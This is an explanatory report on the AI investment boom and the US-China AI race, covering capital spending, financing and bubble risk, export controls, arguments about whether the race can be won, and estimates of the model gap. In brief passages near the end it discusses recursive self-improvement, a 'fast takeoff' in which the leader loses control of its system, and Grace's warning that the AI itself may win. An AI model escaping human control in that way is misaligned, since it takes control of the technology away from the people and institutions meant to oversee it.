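Companies spend so much on data centers partly because they expect AI to have only a few winners. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told Day and Bang (2026), in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*, that the big four expect AI computing to be a market where the winner takes all or most of it, and that "none of them is willing to lose." The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gave a similar explanation in June. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, the companies are all making the same bet at the same time because they think only a handful will dominate. In such a market, a company either gets one of the few good positions or gets very little.

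Second, companies order early because memory and grid connections are scarce. Customers have reserved almost all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028, according to Moody's, and a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. A company that waits until 2027 to see whether demand is real may have nothing to sell until 2029 or later. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year.

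In the third step, companies have to respond to their rivals' orders. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, describes a cycle in which Amazon has a reason to spend more each time Microsoft does, and vice versa. Each round is easy to justify because these companies can afford it. Smaller companies are more desperate, since the giants could buy up the land, power and cooling equipment they need.

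Finally, executives consider underinvesting a worse mistake than overinvesting. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because Google could find other uses for the equipment. Executives investing shareholders' money therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. According to R&D World (2026), a chief executive who underinvests while rivals don't may fall behind in capacity, talent and customers, so heavy spending is the safer personal choice even if the whole industry ends up in an arms race.

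Spending to defend a position can still lose money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a test of whether a data center pays for itself. Each year's AI revenue has to cover running costs, the cost of the assets divided by their useful life, and the return investors require on the money tied up. Suppose a company spends $200 billion, running costs are $20 billion a year and investors require a 10% annual return. If the equipment lasts six years, the company needs about $73 billion a year (33 + 20 + 20). If better chips make it obsolete after three years, the company needs about $107 billion a year. Google assumes a useful life of six years for servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65% of its spending on computing infrastructure, and seven to 40 years for data centers.

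Jason Furman doubts that AI companies can win the dominant position they are spending enormous sums to get. In *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (Krugman, 2026), he points out that Google Search and Facebook kept their users because everyone else used them, whereas a customer can easily switch from Claude to ChatGPT. He adds that older models are good enough for most purposes. His argument applies better to chatbots than to cloud computing, where customers with years of data and software on one company's servers can't leave as easily.

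### How much of it is ordinary demand

Companies would build many data centers even without a race, because customers are waiting to use them. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German investors' report. Amazon's cloud backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill, more than doubled to $578 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the spending in October, saying that it might be more convenient to spread it over 25 years, but that the opportunity was here now and the cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years.

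Rising rents for older chips are the best evidence that companies have not built too many data centers, since overbuilding would make those chips cheaper to rent. CoreWeave reported that rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose 30 to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave's chief executive said the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers immediately.

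The labs' sales are growing quickly too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. They attribute the data center boom to current and expected demand, but they also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which means much of that demand is still a forecast.

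It is hard to say how much of the cloud companies' growth comes from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that they don't publish separate figures for AI, and that conventional services such as web hosting probably still brought in most of their cloud revenue at the start of the year. A bigger difficulty is that AI labs are among the largest customers. About half of OpenAI's compute goes into research and training, largely because its rivals are training models too. When a lab rents 100,000 chips to stay ahead of another lab, the cloud company's backlog includes the order without showing that it comes from the race.

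### How they pay for it

Until recently, the big companies paid for data centers out of their own earnings. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus its capital expenditure. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

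An equity research firm in London expects the gap to keep growing. It projects that these four companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash over the same period (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The implied $1.2 trillion of cash is a little under two years' worth at the 2026 rate, so the projection probably covers only 2027 and 2028, which would mean average spending of $900 billion a year. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027 alone, so the gap could well be larger.

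Borrowing covers part of the spending. Moody's put the debt of the five American companies at about $770 billion in mid-2026. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including about $1 trillion of data center leases that haven't started yet. For its projects in Louisiana and Texas, Meta pays 20% of the expected $41 billion cost, outside investors own the rest, and Meta pays rent from 2028 and 2029. Meta gets the computing power without borrowing the full price itself, but it still owes the rent if demand is lower than expected.

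Many of the outside lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies without a bank. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that these funds' loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. The funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders therefore seem to think AI companies are about as risky as other borrowers, while share prices imply that AI companies will earn exceptionally high profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that lenders may be underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating the profits.

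Suppliers also invest in their own customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a cloud company buys a stake in a lab, and the lab spends the money on computing power, mostly from the same cloud company. The cloud company gains revenue, and when the lab's costs rise, the lab raises more money at a higher valuation, which makes the stake worth more. Chipmakers do something similar. CoreWeave expects customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing a plan by Meta to raise $95 billion.

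Such deals are reasonable if the lab's own customers eventually pay enough. If they don't, the cloud company loses revenue, the value of its stake and the tenant for its data centers all at once. CoreWeave is less able to absorb such losses than its larger competitors, since it owes about $47 billion and its interest costs last quarter were four times its operating income.

### Does rivalry explain the spending?

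If companies built data centers only to meet demand, each company's spending would follow its own sales. Rivalry would also lead companies to spend when no customers were waiting, keep spending when their shareholders objected, and collectively build more than they could use profitably.

Meta fits the rivalry explanation best. Its profit comes mainly from advertising, so it can't point to a backlog like Amazon's, yet it plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. It told investors that Muse, its AI system, is expensive to run and should become profitable once costs fall and revenue grows. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a sharp rise in spending from 2023 at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but nothing comparable at Apple, which could have afforded it. This suggests that believing AI matters and having the money are not enough to make a company build data centers. But Apple also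 has no large cloud business to supply, so a lack of demand alone could explain why it held back.

Shareholders have repeatedly objected to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July, the day after it raised its spending plan to as much as $205 billion. In October it reported that cloud revenue had doubled, and its shares fell 12.3% in a day. It still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Alphabet may fear losing its place in the AI race more than it fears its investors, although its managers may also know more about their customers than the investors do.

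Analysts have raised their 2027 spending forecasts for the five American companies by an average of 183%, compared with a usual 33%, and the revisions were the largest in at least a decade for all five. These simultaneous increases could come from companies matching each other's announcements or from an unexpected surge in demand, so their timing is weak evidence for either explanation.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates that companies competing for a few dominant positions invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much where lower prices attract few extra customers. But the paper assumes that such a contest exists and then calculates its cost from company accounts and published deals, so it can't show that the contest is real. Widespread idle capacity would show that companies have built too much, but it hasn't appeared,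 and rising rents suggest that buyers are using what has been built so far.

Most likely, demand explains why the data centers fill up and rivalry explains much of the hurry to build them. Sequoia Capital's essay argues that a company certain that AI would transform the world, but with no competitors, would take its time building. It could earn some revenue first, learn from each building and avoid owning the wrong design when the technology changed.

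### Is it a bubble?

In a conversation with Krugman and Furman on November 12, Jared Bernstein, who was President Biden's chief economist, put the AI industry's spending since 2024 at over $1 trillion and its plans through 2030 at around $6 trillion. Because chips wear out in five or six years, he estimates that the industry needs $2–3 trillion of revenue to justify the plans, but it has just under $300 billion. In CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics says that sustained spending at this level would require $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely.

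Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks the worry is overblown because the labs' fast-growing revenue shows that people will pay. But *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which she co-wrote, argues that the big companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending. Spending on this scale is therefore evidence that the companies expect an enormous boom, but they could be wrong.

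Furman takes neither side. He called Tesla a bubble in 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000%. He notes that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. An investment with a 90% chance of losing everything is still worth making, on average, if it returns more than ten times the amount invested when it succeeds. That argument works for an investor who can spread the risk, but it is less comforting for everyone else, because at these odds a crash is by far the most likely outcome.

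Some historians argue that even a bubble can benefit society. John Turner of Queen's University Belfast speaks of a "useful bubble", citing Victorian railways and dot-com companies, where many investors lost their money but society got the infrastructure sooner. The argument is weaker for AI because railway tracks last for decades, while most of the money in a data center goes on chips that last about six years. The buildings and grid connections would survive a crash, but they account for less of the spending. Aldasoro and colleagues also found little evidence that past investment booms, including the dot-com one, raised economic growth in the years that followed.

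### What a crash would do

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the boom's effect on GDP and unemployment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and computer equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that companies import 75% of it, so most of the money raises output in other countries. The buildout alone has therefore raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These figures leave out any gain in productivity from AI.

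If the building stopped and the gains in share prices disappeared, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, well short of a recession. But Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one point on average when earlier investment booms ended, and most of all after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to the economy. Furman stresses that his is only one model. It may also miss the damage from hidden debts that Bernstein worries about.

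A fall in AI stocks would hurt savings most directly. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared, so anyone whose pension is in a broad stock fund is heavily invested in AI. Moody's expects banks and private credit funds to take on more of the risk from borrowing, and the BIS working paper finds that financial trouble at one company could spread to others through the stakes and loans that connect them.

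A crash would affect most people through their jobs. Furman noted in the same conversation that stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions. But he fears that in a recession companies would lay people off, replace them with AI and never rehire them. "That terrifies me," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. A financial crash could then bring forward the job losses that people fear from AI, even while investment in AI was falling.

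A crash would slow the development of the most advanced AI, but how much would depend on which companies could still pay for it. Moody's expects higher borrowing costs to restrain the companies with the least financial flexibility first, which would leave more of the field to companies like Microsoft and Google. Indebted owners would have to sell their chips cheaply, as the BIS paper describes, because few buyers want such specialized hardware in a slump. Large training runs would probably become rarer as investors withdrew, while running existing models became cheaper until the chips wore out. AI could therefore keep spreading through the economy for several years after the race to build it had slowed.

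## Why governments treat AI as a race, and whether it has a finish line

A government can keep building AI for longer than a company that depends on investors, because it also wants military strength and influence abroad, neither of which has to earn a profit. The United States and China both promote AI at home, but they use different methods, and it isn't clear that they have the same goal.

### What Washington does

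The American government pays for little of the buildout itself and mostly removes obstacles for the companies paying for it. On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its plan for winning the race, President Trump signed an order called *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, chips and equipment they depend on. Trump told federal agencies to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for these projects, to look for ways to exempt them from environmental reviews, and to offer them federal land, including sites on military bases.

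An order can't change existing law, so Trump also needed Congress. On December 3, 2026, he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which covers energy and infrastructure projects of all kinds. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*, the act gives opponents less time to sue, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to halt construction. In return, data center developers have to pay for the power plants and power lines that supply them. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported that he presented the law as a way to compete with China, which he said had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while America had built one.

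The Pentagon is the US government's main buyer of AI. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfare, and the contracts provide for the companies and the military to share information.

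Federal agencies have committed less money to AI than the headlines suggest. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts, meaning the most the government could end up paying, at $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the federal total. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts the money agencies have committed at $7.2 billion, about 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this year.

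The government has influence over the labs beyond the money it pays them. The administration listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk for refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон*, Anthropic challenged the listing in court while the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, xAI and others. A lab that sets conditions on military work can therefore expect its rivals to take the work.

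Export controls are meant to slow the other side. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. If all of them were H200s, their peak computing power would have equaled about three-quarters of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

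Chinese companies could use the chips without owning them by renting computing time in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tries to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 0.04% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Operators can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centers, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

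The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, so chip policy now involves more than trade officials.

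Chip policy has been inconsistent partly because officials disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration believed that whichever country built artificial general intelligence first would dominate permanently, so they tried to keep the best chips out of China. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. On that view, it is better to sell chips to China than to give Chinese companies a reason to build their own.

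The administration has also tried, with less success, to override the states, several of which have passed their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the industry's argument for trying again. One trade group estimates that a single national rulebook would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, because the group assumes businesses would adopt AI faster.

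That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and ordered some broadband funding cut off for states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. It also reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's objections.

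The leading bill in Congress would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for developers of the largest models. Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and Democrats won both houses in November.

### What Beijing does

The Chinese government invests public money more directly. In 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national fund for the chip industry. A 60 billion yuan fund for AI followed in January 2025. Both are large for public funds but small compared with the American companies' capital expenditure.

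Chinese labs also have much less private money than American ones. Several of their leaders say they want to build artificial general intelligence, but Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised around $2 billion in total, according to Transformer. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Beijing's main plan for AI focuses on adoption. The State Council's AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% of potential users to adopt AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population, and Transformer notes that it never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place,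 which it would probably have to do to make a serious attempt to build AGI first.

This is good evidence about Beijing's priorities but weaker evidence about its intentions. A government could keep a military program out of its published plans, or change its mind quickly if artificial general intelligence looked close. Still, if Chinese leaders were already racing to build it, they would probably have concentrated their scarce chips, and they haven't.

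China regulates AI more closely than the United States does in some respects. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots with the authorities and keep their answers within political limits. The State Council has talked about a general AI law for years without passing one. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems' whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. People who claim that U.S. regulation would let China win therefore underestimate how much China already regulates AI.

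### How companies and governments cite each other

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Each race gives people in the other a reason to hurry.

Companies began to cite China soon after the State Council published its 2017 plan. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a giant project to build artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to senators about a scandal over Facebook's handling of users' personal data, said that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese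 ones.

This later became a standard argument against AI laws. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the ground that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and tied it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

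Governments cite the companies in turn. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called the military's adoption of AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He wrote that the military must accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means making an AI system do what its operators intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that barriers created by testing and contracting rules now count as operational risks.

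Chinese releases have the same effect. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and Sacks said the model proved Trump was right to revoke it. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, Sacks called it evidence that regulation and bans on data centers are "how you lose the AI race", according to the newsletter Debate Arguments.

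American statements then make caution harder in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the US government's plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

Some of these companies profit from the story of a race, but that doesn't make it false. It is more revealing that companies draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants tighter export controls because it believes there is a race, while Nvidia says America wins the race by selling its technology to the world. Each policy would help the company proposing it. Transformer's account may be biased too, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for research groups that promoted export controls. Transformer discloses this connection.

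### The case that someone could win

Trump described AI as a contest with a winner in a post on September 14, 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026) quotes the post, in which he also says that China is the only one happy about the opposition to data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the real danger to AI safety is letting any other country set the global standard. His argument doesn't need a finish line, because even a temporary lead could help a country shape rules that others later adopt.

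Two essays from 2024 give a reason to think a lead could last. Dario Amodei proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Backed by superior military power, the group would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they moved toward democracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar buildout to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. He soon started an investment fund that buys mainly energy, chip and data center companies and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, so he will profit if governments and companies take his advice.

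The mechanism that matters most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, and AI that can do its own research makes progress ten times faster. When the leader builds such AI, it is ahead by three months of ordinary progress. By the time the rival builds it three months later, the leader has made another 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. Both then move at the same speed, so the gap stays at 30 months' worth, but the rival can now cover that distance in three months.

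In this example the lead grows tenfold in capability but stays at three months in calendar time. It becomes permanent only if the leader uses those three months to stop its rival, or if the rival lacks the compute to ever reach the same level. American companies have a large advantage in compute, so people who believe in this mechanism care a lot about chips. Some members of Congress take the possibility seriously and want to regulate it. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewritten House bill would require labs to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement.

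AI can provide a military advantage before such a system exists. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026), a paper that the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced with Austria's defense ministry, describes how the United States used AI against Iran in February 2026. The Pentagon's Maven system, running on Claude and software from the defense company Palantir, helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In earlier tests, 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of 2,000 from the Iraq War. The paper, subtitled *The Race That Isn't One*, argues that there are two contests. Most countries can get good enough AI without building frontier models, but for the United States and China, Späth says, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post".

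Choosing targets faster is a real advantage, but America already had far stronger forces than Iran. The question with China is whether AI could neutralize the country's nuclear weapons. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that it could, because many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

### The case that there is no finish line

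Arbel and Tokson mainly argue that the AI race has no end, unlike the space race, which had a clear one in the Moon landing. A country that gets ahead has to keep racing. They argue that it could win for good only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and that if politicians mean this, they should say so.

They also argue that the leader's progress helps its rivals advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computation reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The leader's models can also help competitors directly. Anthropic says that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material.

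Leaders in some technologies have stayed ahead for decades because the skill lies in factories and can't be copied from a paper. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These exceptions weaken their argument more than they acknowledge, because AI depends on those chips. A race limited by chips would favor America, but they expect electricity to be a limit as well, which would favor China because it builds power plants faster.

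Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with older inventions. Edison got rich from electricity and Benz from cars, but neither invention gave its home country lasting dominance, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, while a country that is behind in AI has slightly worse AI.

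Alexander calculates that even if AI made the economy grow 20% a year, a country two years ahead would be only about 40% richer than its rival. China was about two years behind when he wrote. At the same growth rate, a three-month lead would make a country less than 5% richer. Russia's economy was ten times the size of Ukraine's, and that did not guarantee victory.

Alexander accepts one exception, a "fast takeoff" in which AI improves itself so quickly that thousands of years of ordinary progress take months or even days. A small lead could then be decisive, but nobody would have time to test one version before the next arrived, so the winner would probably lose control of its own system. He concludes that people can't consistently treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety and as a decisive one when discussing China.

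The strongest answer to Alexander is that something between the two could happen. AI might speed up research enough to give the leader a brief military advantage while staying under the leader's control. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but four years is a long time for a country facing a hostile power with such a monopoly.

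Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the field's future, argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of this race may be the AI itself. In one of her surveys, nearly half of the more than 550 researchers put at least a 10% chance on human-level AI having extremely bad effects. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because somebody else might sprint less carefully.

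The sprinter has a reasonable argument if the ice will break anyway, as in Tan's model of two rivals about to deploy. Grace replies that the danger may depend on how many people run, and that people on the ice can talk to each other. As the earlier payoff tables showed, whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much danger each additional runner adds.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, thinks it is a mistake to see AI as a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he describes several contests, including those to build the best models, control compute, spread each country's technology abroad, and use AI in robots, factories and weapons. Kahl and Mitre count at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. The United States clearly leads in compute, but China could lead in cheap models and in machines, since the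 two countries' best models already differ only marginally in drafting, translation and routine coding. Kahl expects a world with two AI powers that are strong in different things.

Someone who believes in a decisive lead could answer that these contests are connected. If the best model can design better robots, weapons and chips, then leading in models eventually means leading in everything else. Kahl's picture fits the present better, because AI still needs people, factories and years of work to change an industry.

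A competition without a finish line can still be dangerous. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. If a country came to believe, even wrongly, that its rival was about to build a superweapon, it might attack first.

### Does inventing AI matter as much as using it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, links national power to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI, which nearly every industry can use. He argues that these technologies make a country rich only after thousands of ordinary firms have learned to use them. He therefore distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy.

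The historical evidence comes from Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial power. Ding credits this to the large number of mechanical engineers the United States trained, who spread modern machine tools through its factories. In his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding argued that Western observers overestimated Soviet technology after the Second World War because they looked at what Soviet scientists invented and missed how little of it reached the economy.

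He then applied the same test to China using the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of measures. Ding sorted these into innovation measures, such as the research budgets of top firms, and diffusion measures, such as links between universities and businesses. A lower number means a better average rank.

| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
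| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China was almost level with America at inventing but far behind at spreading inventions. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. China had only 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding concluded that claims about American regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water". Ding also concluded that funding community colleges and advice for small businesses could matter as much as funding star researchers.

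Ding's evidence is dated. His figures come from 2017 to 2021, and in 2023 he still thought that Chinese language models trailed by years, which is no longer true. He also says that his theory is about economic growth and applies less to military power, where being first can matter more. Even there, a country can be the first to field an advanced weapon but slow to supply it to the rest of its forces.

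The theory has held up better than the numbers. Electrified factories made America rich, while Edison's company did not make it dominant, which agrees with Alexander's argument. With its AI+ plan, Beijing is trying to fix the weakness Ding identified. The American debate is mostly about who has the best model, even though Federal Reserve economists find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. If Ding is right, a country could suffer little from reaching the frontier a few months late, and getting there first would not guarantee that it stays ahead.

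### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a test and count the months between the first American model to reach that score and the Chinese model. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, comparing open-weight and closed models often means comparing the two countries as well.

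| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, September 2023 | language models in general | years |
| Asia Society, 2026 | the frontier models of the two countries | 2–3 months, down from 12–14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | open-weight and closed models, on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | the best open-weight model and the best public closed models, on general benchmarks | about 3 months |

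Raschka, a machine learning researcher, used scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis for his calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The open-weight model in the comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the same method, the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind, so China leads the United States among models that anyone can download.

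Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap about twice as large, probably because it tests one difficult skill. A lab that trains on a leader's outputs may catch up faster on familiar kinds of questions than on long tasks such as breaking into a network. General benchmarks also combine many abilities, and American and Chinese models now both do well on the easier ones, which makes the gap look smaller. The gap also depends on the date, since it shrinks when a Chinese lab releases a new model and grows when an American lab does.

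All of these methods compare models that outsiders can use. Labs have stronger models that they haven't released, and if American labs hold theirs back for longer, the true gap is wider. A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability when progress is fast, as the example of self-improving AI showed.

America tightened export controls during much of the period when the gap was shrinking. This doesn't show that the controls don't work, though some people have drawn that conclusion, because the gap might have shrunk faster without them. But a gap of three to seven months is hard to reconcile with a strategy that needs a long and secure lead.

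### The missile gap

The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after fielding its first ones, and 500 a year or two later. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

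People who wanted more American missiles, including Air Force officers and politicians, repeated the higher estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had found little evidence of a large missile force, but he couldn't explain this publicly without revealing secret intelligence.

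From August 1960, satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union than the planes had. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The gap was in America's favor, since it had several times as many long-range missiles, counting those on submarines.

Learning the truth didn't stop the race. The Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the weakness of his own force. The Soviet Union then built long-range missiles so quickly that it passed the United States around 1970.

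The comparison with AI fits only in part. Chinese models are close behind American ones, and anyone can download them and check, whereas Soviet missiles were a secret. But China's published plans and scattered chips don't support the belief that Beijing is sprinting to build artificial general intelligence first. As in 1960, some of the people who repeat this belief would profit from a bigger program.

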